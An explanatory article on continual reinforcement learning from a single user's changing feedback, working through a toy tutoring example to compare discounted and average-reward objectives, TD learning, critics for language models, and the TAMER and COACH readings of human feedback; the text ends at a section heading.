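# Continual reinforcement learning from a user's changing feedback

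## Learning from one user without a break

Continual reinforcement learning from a user's changing feedback is the problem of building a system that works with one person over a long period and keeps adjusting its behaviour to that person's reactions, even as their wishes, or how they express them, change. One example is a tutoring program that teaches the same student every day for a year. Another is the household robot that Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use as a running example in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The robot's makers can train it in simulated homes, but only its owners can teach it where they keep things and which behaviours they want it to avoid.

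The theory behind such systems comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the study of how a learner can find out by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the classical approach, in which a person writes down a stationary reward function, a scoring rule that stays the same throughout training. Users are less constant than such a rule, since students, for example, pick up skills, get bored and have exams.

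### States, rewards and value

RL breaks an interaction into steps. At step t, the learner observes a state sₜ (a description of the current situation) and takes an action aₜ. The environment, which here includes the user, then produces a reward rₜ₊₁ (a single number) and a new state sₜ₊₁. The learner chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

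*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is demanding when the model includes a human user, because the state must contain everything in the shared history that still affects how the person will react.

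The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's present value by γ. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is myopic.

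The learner can't observe a return in advance, so it uses a value function to predict it. The true value of a state s under a policy π is V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], the expected return when the learner starts in s and follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the learner takes action a in s and then follows π. Since the return equals the next reward r plus γ times the return from the next state s′, true values satisfy V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this relation to correct the learner's predictions after every step.

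### Answer or explain

A toy tutoring problem gives a numerical example. In state N, the user asks a basic question. If the learner answers it, the user gives a rating of +1 and stays in N with another basic question. If the learner instead explains the underlying idea, it earns 0, but the user moves to state H, does harder work there, rates the help +3 and returns to N. After step 1,000, the user faces a deadline and rates the help in H only +1.

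| State | What the learner does | Reward up to step 1,000 | Reward afterwards | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | answers | +1 | +1 | N |
| N | explains | 0 | 0 | H |
| H | helps with harder work | +3 | +1 | N |

Before the deadline, a learner that always answers averages 1 per step, while one that always explains alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. Which policy has the higher discounted return depends on γ. Starting from N, answering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) and explaining forever is worth 3γ/(1 − γ²), so explaining is better when 3γ > 1 + γ, or γ > 0.5. At γ = 0.9, answering is worth 10 and explaining about 14.2. At γ = 0.2, answering is worth 1.25 and explaining 0.625. From the deadline on, explaining averages only 0.5 per step, and answering is better at every γ.

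In the example, each rating is assumed to reflect only how the user feels about the help at that step. A real student might well see the value of a good explanation and rate it highly right away, in which case the immediate reward would already encourage good explanations.

### Tasks with an end and tasks without one

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, divide RL tasks into episodic and continuing ones. In an episodic task, such as a video game, the environment returns to an initial state at the end of each episode, and only the reward within the episode matters. In a continuing task, the interaction goes on and every reward matters. Their examples include content recommendation and inventory management, where the designer does not control the environment and so cannot reset it. A long relationship with one user is also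 a continuing task, because nobody can return a student, for example, to the level of knowledge or trust they had in September.

Without an end, the plain sum of rewards is useless as a goal, because it can grow to infinity under good and mediocre policies alike. Discounting repairs the sum: with γ below 1 and bounded rewards it stays finite. The alternative is to maximise the average reward per step. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, define it as

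r̄(π) = Σₛ d(s) r(s)

where d(s) is the long-run fraction of time that the learner spends in state s under π, and r(s) is the reward it can expect there. Always explaining splits the time evenly between N and H, so before the deadline r̄ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5.

Naik and colleagues want researchers to maximize average reward instead of discounted reward in continuing tasks. For a fixed γ, a policy is usually called optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. A table with one entry per state can always represent such a policy. A neural network that has to cover far more situations than it has parameters usually cannot, and among the policies it can represent, one may do better in some states and another in others. "Best policy" is then undefined until someone chooses how to weight the states. A natural choice is to weight them by how often the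 learner visits them, which is equivalent to using the average reward, because the weighted mean of the discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals r̄ for any γ. In the tutor example with γ = 0.2, explaining is worth 0.625 from N and 3.125 from H, so the mean is 1.875, and 0.8 × 1.875 = 1.5, the average reward.

Yet a learner in N that compares the two options at γ = 0.2 will answer. Naik and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a choice between +1 at once and +2 after five steps. Common algorithms act greedily on discounted values in each state, so changing γ changes the problem they solve. In theory, raising γ towards 1 fixes this, because above some critical value (0.5 for the tutor) the discounted choice also maximises the average reward. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer does not know beforehand, and most algorithms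 become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) makes the same case against discounting, though it acknowledges that a γ close to 1 can succeed, particularly when the best action is clearly better than the alternatives.

### The standard recipe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form that made it famous, sidesteps these difficulties by cutting the problem into pieces that end. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote model responses, which the team trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and the team broke each ranking into pairwise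 comparisons. On these it fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a score r(x, y). Fitting means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the response that the contractor preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The assumption underneath, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the wider the gap in scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring response. Finally an RL algorithm adjusted the language model to produce high-scoring responses on 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained version.

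Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the RL stage takes place in what Ouyang and colleagues call a "bandit environment", which presents a random prompt, takes one response, scores it and ends the episode. Training therefore doesn't account for how a response affects the user's next question. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the contractors might disagree with the users who wrote the prompts about what a prompt was asking for.

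Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) when they deploy it, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them. The article treats this as a protection as well as a limitation. If every reaction changed the weights, malicious users could easily make the model racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably erase its earlier training.

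### One user, indefinitely

When the same user keeps giving feedback and the system keeps learning from it, there are no resets, and standard algorithms depend on resets. Wan and colleagues ran four algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, with ten runs of three million steps each. In three of the tasks, none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Wan and colleagues then added random resets to a starting state, with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per step. This change alone raised the final reward rate of one algorithm, soft actor-critic, by 201% in a standing-up task and 1,384% in a swimming task, but it made almost no difference to any algorithm in a pushing task. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) also reports that soft actor-critic performs poorly without resets.

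The reasons differed between the tasks. In the standing-up task, one robot settled into a poor posture and explored too little to get out of it. In the swimming task, the angle of the robot's front tip drifted from 0 to −50 radians within a million steps, so the learner kept receiving values it had never seen. Folding the angle back into a single turn, which changes nothing physical, improved three of the algorithms by 347% to 1,608%. A user's history can drift in the same way, although simulated robots are only weak evidence about people. Wan and colleagues also picked tasks in which the robot can, after an initial phase, get from any position to any other. Without that property, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy, because a mistake may be impossible to undo, as when it leads a user to cancel the subscription.

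The data also differ from those in the standard recipe, where prompts from many people make up a dataset that the developer can shuffle, split and reread. One user produces a single ordered stream, and what comes next depends on what the learner did before. A tutor that always answers never reaches H, so it gathers no evidence about H however long the stream runs. Nobody can replay last week with a different policy to see how the same student would have done.

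Delayed effects distinguish this setting from a contextual bandit. In a bandit, the learner sees a situation, picks an action and collects a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation, so it can judge each choice on its own. A tutor built on that assumption always answers in N, because answering earns 1 there and explaining earns 0. If it reaches H by chance, it learns that helping there earns +3, but it cannot credit the explanation that led there. Over the first 1,000 steps it collects 1,000 points, while a tutor that explains collects 1,500. More data would not help, since its estimates of the immediate rewards are already correct. After the deadline, answering every time happens to be the right choice.

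A person's ratings can change even when what they want does not. Metz and colleagues make feedback depend on a "feedback state" that includes the person's knowledge and tiredness, the interface, and the learner itself. Continual learning from such feedback might seem to require only more frequent rounds of ordinary RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the comparison and optimisation stages continuously, collecting new judgements on the latest policy and training a new reward model each time. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a policy already faces a non-stationary task when it trains while its reward model is still changing.

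We can test that on the tutor by assuming that it has explained from the start and that its developer retrains it every 500 steps, with a method that looks ahead and maximises average reward. The policy released at step 1,000 explains, which is correct on the evidence so far. Over the next 500 steps it earns 0.5 per step when 1 was available, a loss of 250 points. Retraining at step 1,500 may not fix this. Transformer describes the usual update as retraining on everything the model had already learned plus the new material. By step 1,500 the tutor has been in H 750 times, 500 of them with a rating of +3 and 250 with +1. The pooled average is 2.33, so explaining still appears to earn about 1.17 per step and the policy doesn't change. Retraining switches the tutor to answering only if the pooled average is below 2, which doesn't happen until after step 2,000.

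A developer who retrained more often, and only on recent feedback, would lose much less. With an update after every step, periodic retraining becomes continual learning, so the gap between them is one of degree, unlike the bandit's error. But discarding old feedback has a drawback. If the deadline passes and the user has time for harder work again, a tutor that has switched to answering won't find out, because its ratings in N stay at +1.

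## How temporal-difference learning works when interaction does not end

Temporal-difference learning lets a learner update before all the rewards have arrived by using its own predictions in place of future rewards. A tutor that works with one student for a year needs this because it cannot wait until the year ends to find out whether its explanations helped.

### From the Bellman equation to an update rule

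The relation that true values satisfy, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], is the Bellman equation. It makes the value of a state an average of r + γV(s′) over everything that can happen next. A learner can estimate an average from samples that arrive one at a time by moving a running estimate a small fraction α, the step size, towards each new sample. Here the sample contains V(s′), which the learner does not know, so it uses its current estimate. The result is TD(0), the simplest form of TD learning:

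δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The TD error δ is positive when a step went better than predicted and negative when it went worse. TD learning uses one estimate to correct another, which is called bootstrapping.

The table follows a tutor that always explains, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and both estimates starting at 0.

| Step | Move | Reward | TD error | V(N) afterwards | V(H) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
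| 1 | N to H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | H to N | +3 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | N to H | 0 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.3 |
| 4 | H to N | +3 | 2.724 | 0.027 | 0.572 |
| 5 | N to H | 0 | 0.488 | 0.076 | 0.572 |

The +3 at step 2 raises only V(H). At step 3 the tutor explains again and receives no reward, but it reaches a state with an estimated value of 0.3. The TD error is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and V(N) starts to rise, so the explanation begins to get credit for the +3.

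The estimates settle where V(N) = 0.9V(H) and V(H) = 3 + 0.9V(N), which gives 15.8 for H and, as before, 14.2 for N. V(N) is only about 5.3 after 100 steps. It reaches about 14.1 after 1,000 steps, just as the deadline arrives and makes that estimate wrong.

### Traces and action values

TD(0) changes only the state that the learner has just left. Eligibility traces let a single TD error correct earlier states as well. Each state has a trace, z(s), which goes up by 1 when the learner visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Every state's value then moves by αδz(s). For a neural network with weights w, *Reinforcement Learning* gives the same rule with a decaying sum of gradients:

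zₜ = γλzₜ₋₁ + ∇V(sₜ)

w ← w + αδₜzₜ

With λ = 0.8, the factor γλ is 0.72. At step 2 of the table, N would have a trace of 0.72, and V(N) would rise by 0.1 × 3 × 0.72 = 0.216. TD(0) raised V(N) only at step 3, by 0.027.

Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0) again. Setting λ = 1 gives an online version of Monte Carlo learning, according to *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020). Monte Carlo learning ordinarily waits for an episode to end and then uses the observed return. Values of λ in between mix short and long returns. The classic analysis compared TD(λ)'s updates with their target only at the end of an episode, so it was of little use for a learner whose episode never ends. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) provides a target that exists at every step. Ordinary TD(λ) approximates this target, and a modified update matches it exactly.

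State values alone don't tell the tutor what to do in N. Sarsa, which takes its name from the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′, learns action values instead:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa(λ) adds a trace for each state–action pair. Q-learning replaces Sarsa's Q(s′, a′) with the highest action value in s′, whichever action the learner takes next.

The tutor still has to try explaining before it can learn that explaining is good. Suppose it has only ever answered, so Q(N, answer) has reached its correct value of 10 while the other values are still 0. Explaining once and then going back to answering is worth 0.9 × (3 + 0.9 × 10) = 10.8, so explaining is the better choice. With Q-learning and a step size of 0.1, Q(N, explain) passes 10 on the 41st attempt. With traces at λ = 1, it passes 10 on the 25th. A tutor that experiments only once every 100 steps would need thousands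 of steps either way, but the deadline is step 1,000.

### Actor and critic

An actor-critic method stores the policy separately from the values. The critic learns V by TD, and the actor adjusts the policy's parameters θ with the same TD error:

θ ← θ + αδ∇log π(a|s)

A positive error δ makes the last action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a tutor in N answers half the time and explains half the time, the correct values at γ = 0.9 are 12.76 for N and 14.48 for H. When the tutor explains, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 14.48 − 12.76 = +0.28. When it answers, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 12.76 − 12.76 = −0.28. Explaining therefore becomes more likely, even though it earned nothing and answering earned 1. At γ = 0 the errors are −0.5 for explaining and +0.5 for answering, so the policy wrongly shifts toward answering.

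People have trained such systems directly. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) had 13 participants teach a simulated robot to match the movement of one arm with the other. Participants pressed keys to give the robot +1 or −0.5, which the program added to a reward computed from the task. Whether a person's feedback should count as reward is disputed. The actor and critic both used eligibility traces and updated every 30 milliseconds for 10,400 steps, or about five minutes. Participants gave less feedback when they also had to control the robot with their muscles. The discount factor was 0.9 per step, so a reward one second away counted for about 3% of its full value. The study is evidence that actor-critic learning can run on live human feedback, but it provides little evidence about long-term effects.

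### Subtracting the average

For average reward, TD learning keeps a running estimate r̄ of the mean reward and drops γ:

δ = r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

where η sets how fast r̄ moves. V(s) now measures how much more than the average the learner can expect to collect if it starts in s. For the tutor that explains, r̄ settles at 1.5, and H ends up 1.5 above N. If η = 0.1 and everything starts at 0, the first +3 raises V(H) to 0.3 and r̄ to 0.03, and the next explanation has a TD error of 0 − 0.03 + 0.3 − 0 = 0.27. In their 2019 paper, Naik and colleagues trace the first such algorithm to Schwartz in 1993 and an average-reward actor-critic to Konda and Tsitsiklis in 1999.

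Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, propose a hybrid that subtracts r̄ from each reward but keeps γ. Every discounted value contains the same large constant, r̄/(1 − γ), which does not affect the choice of action. For the tutor that explains, this constant is 15 at γ = 0.9, and the values of N and H are 15 − 0.79 and 15 + 0.79. At γ = 0.99 they are 150 − 0.75 and 150 + 0.75. An ordinary learner has to raise its estimates to about 150 and still get the difference of 1.5 between them right. Centering removes the constant, so the learner only has to estimate −0.75 and 0.75.

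In their experiments on a queueing problem, where the learner accepts or rejects incoming jobs, Q-learning's values reached about 1,434 at γ = 0.999 without centering and 0.51 with it. Only the version without centering got worse as γ approached 1. Wan and colleagues later tested TD-based centering on simulated robots in continuing tasks and reported four average gains in reward rate, from 8.5% to 158%.

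Centring may be especially useful when rewards come from people. If a student becomes more generous and rates everything one point higher, the best policy stays the same, but each uncentred value is too low by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99. A centred learner only has to correct its estimate of the average reward. Naik and colleagues added constants from −8 to +8 to the rewards and found that performance stayed much the same for centred Q-learning but not for the uncentred version. However, they changed the constant only between runs, so they did not test a shift during a run, which is what a student would cause.

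### The case for TD

Richard Sutton, who published TD learning in 1988, argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that all learning is continual rather than a special phase. The argument for using TD with a long-term user depends on four more specific premises.

1. The user gives feedback rarely, and often some time after the action that earned it.
2. Actions affect later feedback.
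3. No final outcome arrives that the learner could wait for.
4. Computation and memory per step must stay bounded however long the interaction lasts.

The table below compares how the main alternatives handle these conditions. A whole-response policy gradient is the method used in standard RLHF, which scores a complete response and raises or lowers the probability of all of it.

| Method | Rare, late feedback | Effects on later feedback | No final outcome | Bounded cost |
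|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD with traces | Credit moves back through predictions and traces | Counts them | Updates at every step | Yes, with one trace per weight |
| Monte Carlo returns | Credits all earlier actions, with high variance | Counts them | Needs an artificial cut-off | Stores everything back to the cut-off |
| Whole-response policy gradient | Needs a score for each response | Ignores them | No difficulty | Yes, if the number of samples is fixed |
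| Contextual bandit | Needs a reward matched to each action | Ignores them | No difficulty | Yes |

If actions affect later feedback, bandits and single-response training are unsuitable, which leaves TD and Monte Carlo returns. Unending interaction does not rule out Monte Carlo, because the learner can sum the discounted rewards over 50 steps and ignore the rest. At γ = 0.9, this omits only 0.5% of the total weight, though at γ = 0.99 the same precision takes about 525 steps. Limited memory does not rule out Monte Carlo either, because eligibility traces with λ = 1 can do the same learning without storing the history.

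TD learning is less noisy than learning from long returns. *Eligibility Traces*, a set of course slides by Valenzano and McIlraith, illustrates this with a walker that loses 1 point per step and 1,000 if it falls off a cliff. After one fall, Monte Carlo learning counts the 1,000-point loss against every state on the path, including the ones where the walker did nothing wrong. It would likewise count a student's quitting after 300 sessions against everything the tutor had done. TD(0) would at first count such a loss against only the last state. But TD introduces bias, since it learns from its own predictions, which can be wrong.

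Temporal-difference learning can use little enough memory for small devices. In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) chose actor-critic learning for prosthetic limbs partly because it stores no past samples, so its memory needs stay constant. Those needs can still be large for a language model. A model with 7 billion weights needs 7 billion more numbers for a full set of eligibility traces, and a separate critic of the same size adds another 7 billion.

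### Real use comes in sessions

If a student's session ends each evening and nothing carries over to the next day, each session is an episode. Monte Carlo returns are then available every night, so the case for TD is much weaker.

Something usually carries over from one session to the next, but treating the end of a session as the end of the task sets the value of whatever follows to 0. With one question per session, the tutor would compare 1 for answering with 0 for explaining, and would always answer. With ten questions, it would still make the wrong choice on the last. The remedy is to treat the break as one more step and bootstrap from the estimated value of the next session's opening state. This only works if the tutor can distinguish a student who returns after an explanation from one who returns after an answer.

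Naik and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, centering rewards in a task that really ends. In a maze that gives a reward of -1 per step until the exit, subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so leaving quickly is no better than wandering. A tutor whose student leaves for good as soon as a problem is solved is in a similar position. So the designer has to decide which endings are real before choosing the algorithm.

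### Bootstrapping can blow up

TD can diverge when it combines bootstrapping, function approximation (such as a neural network that shares weights across states) and off-policy data, which is generated by a policy other than the one being evaluated.

A network with a single weight w shows how off-policy TD updates can diverge. Suppose it assigns the value w to one state and 2w to the next, the reward for moving between them is 0, and γ = 0.9. The TD error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so 50 updates make it about 47 times as large, although its correct value is 0. If the learner then moves back to the first state, also for a reward of 0, the error is 0.9w − 2w = −1.1w, the gradient is 2, and the update multiplies w by 0.78. A round trip therefore shrinks w by about 16%. But off-policy data can include the first move many times and the return move only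 rarely, so w can keep growing.

A tutor that learns from logs of an older version, or of other students, runs this risk. One that learns only from its own latest step avoids off-policy data, but with deep networks this has been unstable for other reasons. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, ran well-known algorithms on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, with each transition used once and then discarded. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, typical performance was close to that of a random policy. Classical actor-critic learning, which is on-policy, also failed, so off-policy data cannot be the whole explanation.

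The Stream-X algorithms keep the TD error and the traces and add three kinds of control. They rescale inputs and rewards with running statistics, normalise the signals inside the network (which starts with few connections), and divide each weight's update by a slowly decaying record of its largest recent size. This prevents any weight from moving by more than α in one step, however surprising the reward. With one configuration per algorithm, they often performed about as well as methods that store and reuse data. A version of Q-learning learned Pong from pixels on a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory, raising its win rate from 45% to 97%.

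One experiment by Elsayed and colleagues resembles learning from a user whose feedback changes and then changes back. A simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor that switched between grippy and slippery every two million steps, for ten periods in all. Stream-AC, the actor-critic version, recovered after every switch, and by its fifth visit to each surface it was earning about 850 to 1,000 points more per episode than on its first. The performance of soft actor-critic, which replays up to a million old transitions, collapsed at the first switch and stayed low. Elsayed and colleagues think stale data probably contributed to the initial drop, but they cannot explain why it lasted after the replay buffer had filled with new data. They also can't say how much of Stream-AC's advantage comes from avoiding replay and how much from its other components.

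That addresses the charge of instability but leaves two large gaps. The tasks were episodic, and Elsayed and colleagues leave the continuing setting to future work. The learners also started from scratch and needed a great deal of experience. At 100 exchanges a day, a student would take almost 14 years to supply the 500,000 steps that Pong required, and 55 years to supply one regime of the floor experiment. A tutor for real people therefore has to start from a model that has already learned a great deal.

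### Do language models need a critic?

The people who train such models have largely moved away from value functions. Early RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Many developers then switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

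Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Every token (roughly a word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same Aᵢ. The usual reason for dropping the value function, given in *RSPO* (2026), is to save memory and computation. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) also cite simplicity and distrust of the critic's estimates. They date the shift away from critics in open-source work to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that reached strong results with GRPO.

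On this evidence, a critic is not necessary for strong results on tasks with a final score. But an advantage shared by 50 decisions does little to identify which of them mattered. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses TD to train a critic that treats each utterance as one action. TD therefore has to propagate a reward at the end of a conversation back through perhaps 20 turns instead of many hundreds of tokens. The critic's advantage estimate then replaces the reward model's score in an ordinary policy gradient over tokens.

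In Twenty Questions, where the model has to identify one of 157 words, ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a small GPT-2 model trained with ArCHer beat the much stronger GPT-3.5 with expert prompts. However, the other player in Twenty Questions was also a small language model. Zhou and colleagues left out tutoring and similar dialogue tasks because they need expensive user studies or have measures that do not directly represent success.

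ArCHer also reuses all its past interactions, so its memory use is no longer bounded and it again learns from off-policy data. It guards against the resulting problems by using slowly updated copies of the critic and taking the lower of two value estimates. Learning became unstable when only the latest 48 conversations were kept. But if a student's wishes change, the old conversations that stabilize the critic are also the most likely to mislead it. Training only on a fixed dataset was even riskier. In Twenty Questions, one combination with a plain policy gradient scored −20, worse than simple imitation at −16.8, and reaching −14.1 required extra constraints.

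Later comparisons suggest that critics matter more as tasks get longer. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) reports that in long control tasks without early termination, all critic-free methods performed substantially worse than PPO, though they could do well in a short task such as balancing a pole. Early termination, which a continuing interaction lacks, helps critic-free methods because a failed attempt stops and collects less reward, so the total reward reflects how well the attempt went.

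Wei and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They varied the batch size, meaning the number of complete attempts used for each update. In a pendulum task, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch of 4 when attempts lasted 5 steps, at 256 for 25 steps, and only at 65,536 for 200 steps. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete jobs in a computer terminal over up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computation, 91 GPU-hours against 342. At the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

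One user produces one stream, the smallest possible batch, so these results tend to support using a critic. It is less clear how far they support TD. Wei and colleagues trained their critics on the final outcomes of complete attempts, not on bootstrapped targets, and PPO compared best with GRPO when it bootstrapped lightly. In the control tasks, removing bootstrapping and using the critic only as a baseline changed scores by at most 0.004. The benefit seems to come from having a good prediction to compare with, and much less from replacing unseen rewards with predictions, which a learner without a final outcome has to do. Their critics were also given information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers or grading tests, and no equivalent exists for what a user will want in the future. The terminal results come from a single training run per setting.

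Other work from 2026 aims to make the critic more reliable. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes most of the instability in long reasoning tasks to the optimisation, and finds that small, low-variance policy updates restore stable convergence. It then freezes a trained critic and uses its forecasts to reward attempts before they finish. Rewarding unfinished attempts would suit an interaction that does not end, but a frozen critic cannot adapt to a user who changes. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the critic from a method with turn-level credit explained more of the variation in outcomes late in training than PPO's critic did, at both model sizes. Each method had only one run per size, and each critic was evaluated on its own policy's attempts, so the better fit may only mean that those attempts were easier to predict.

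Some critic-free methods, which train no value network, can now also give credit within an attempt. *TRCA* (2026) describes two of them. GiGPO compares individual steps across attempts that passed through the same state. GraphGPO joins attempts into a graph of states and measures how each step relates to success.

With a real user, a tutor can draft 16 replies to the same question, but the student reads only one, so there are no later reactions to the others to compare. A reward model could score the other 15 replies themselves, and a simulated student could continue those conversations, but the quality of the training would then depend on the quality of the simulation. Comparing steps within the single stream works in the toy problem because the student returns to N repeatedly. In a year of real lessons, the same situation may never occur twice, so the tutor needs to generalise from similar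 situations, which is the purpose of a value function.

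## What a user's feedback measures and how far ahead to look

The calculations so far have treated the student's rating as a reward, a measure of how one step felt that the tutor should add up over time. But a person who presses a button marked "good" may instead mean that the tutor made the right choice, all things considered, or only that it did better than usual. The intended meaning determines how the tutor should update and whether it has to look ahead at all.

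### One rating, three updates

Let h be the number that a person gives after the learner takes action a in state s. On the reward reading, h takes the place of the environment's reward, and the learner has to predict the later effects of its actions for itself. In an actor-critic method, the TD error becomes

δ = h + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the critic and the actor both learn from δ as before.

Pilarski and colleagues took this approach in 2011, using an actor-critic method to let a person train the controller of a prosthetic arm.

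Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed what can be called the approval reading. They argue that an attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before reacting to it, so the reaction labels the action directly. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), fits a model Ĥ of the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. With one table entry per state and action, the update is

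Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The next state does not appear in the rule, so the learner is myopic, with γ = 0.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, prefer an advantage reading. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour in that state. Actor-critic methods use the TD error to change the policy because, if the critic's values are right, this error equals the advantage on average. If the person's feedback is already an advantage, the actor can use it in place of δ:

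θ ← θ + αh∇log π(a|s)

In the resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), "the human replaces the critic" (*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, 2021).

This example again uses the tutor that answers and explains equally often in N, with a critic that has learned the correct values at γ = 0.9. The tutor answers, and the student gives +1. TAMER's estimates start at 0, and α = 0.1. The policy answers with probability σ(θ), where θ is its only parameter.

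| Reading | What the +1 does | Probability of answering next time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Gives a TD error of −0.28 | Falls from 50% to 49.7% |
| Approval (TAMER) | Raises Ĥ(N, answer) from 0 to 0.1 | 100%, as 0.1 is now the highest estimate |
| Advantage (COACH) | Pushes θ up by 0.05 | Rises from 50% to 51.2% |

If the tutor treats feedback as reward, the +1 for answering teaches it to answer less, because an explanation would have led to a +3 one step later. This is right if the student only meant that the answer was pleasant, but if the student meant "yes, do it like that", the tutor has learned the opposite of what the student intended.

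### Why praise fades

The advantage of an action depends on what the learner usually does. For the tutor at γ = 0.9, the advantages in N before the deadline are as follows.

| Usual behaviour in N | Advantage of answering | Advantage of explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | +0.80 |
| Half and half | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Always explains | −0.42 | 0 |

A student whose feedback measures advantage praises the first explanations warmly, later ones less, and eventually none, even though explaining is still as useful as before. An action's advantage is its value minus V(s), which is the average of the action values weighted by how often the learner takes each action. As the probability of explaining approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of explaining, so the advantage of explaining goes to 0.

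With more than two actions, feedback on the same action can even change from positive to negative. If a tutor that used to give bare answers starts giving hints, the hints deserve praise. Once it has learned to explain properly, going back to hints deserves criticism. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers use this strategy deliberately, rewarding rough approximations and then raising the standard. They also think fading praise is useful because it lets the trainer gradually stop giving feedback without announcing that training is over.

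The three kinds of learner react differently when a satisfied student goes quiet. COACH multiplies its update by h, so silence changes nothing. The original TAMER also skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. But a learner that adds up rewards counts the silence as a reward of 0. If the tutor always explains and has learned the correct values, the missing +3 in H produces a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 14.2 − 15.8 = −3, and the tutor starts to unlearn the behavior that satisfied the student.

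TAMER has trouble with praise that weakens but does not stop. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the burst TAMER had learned to predict, so its estimate of the reward for staying dropped below its estimate for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

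### Do people really give advantages?

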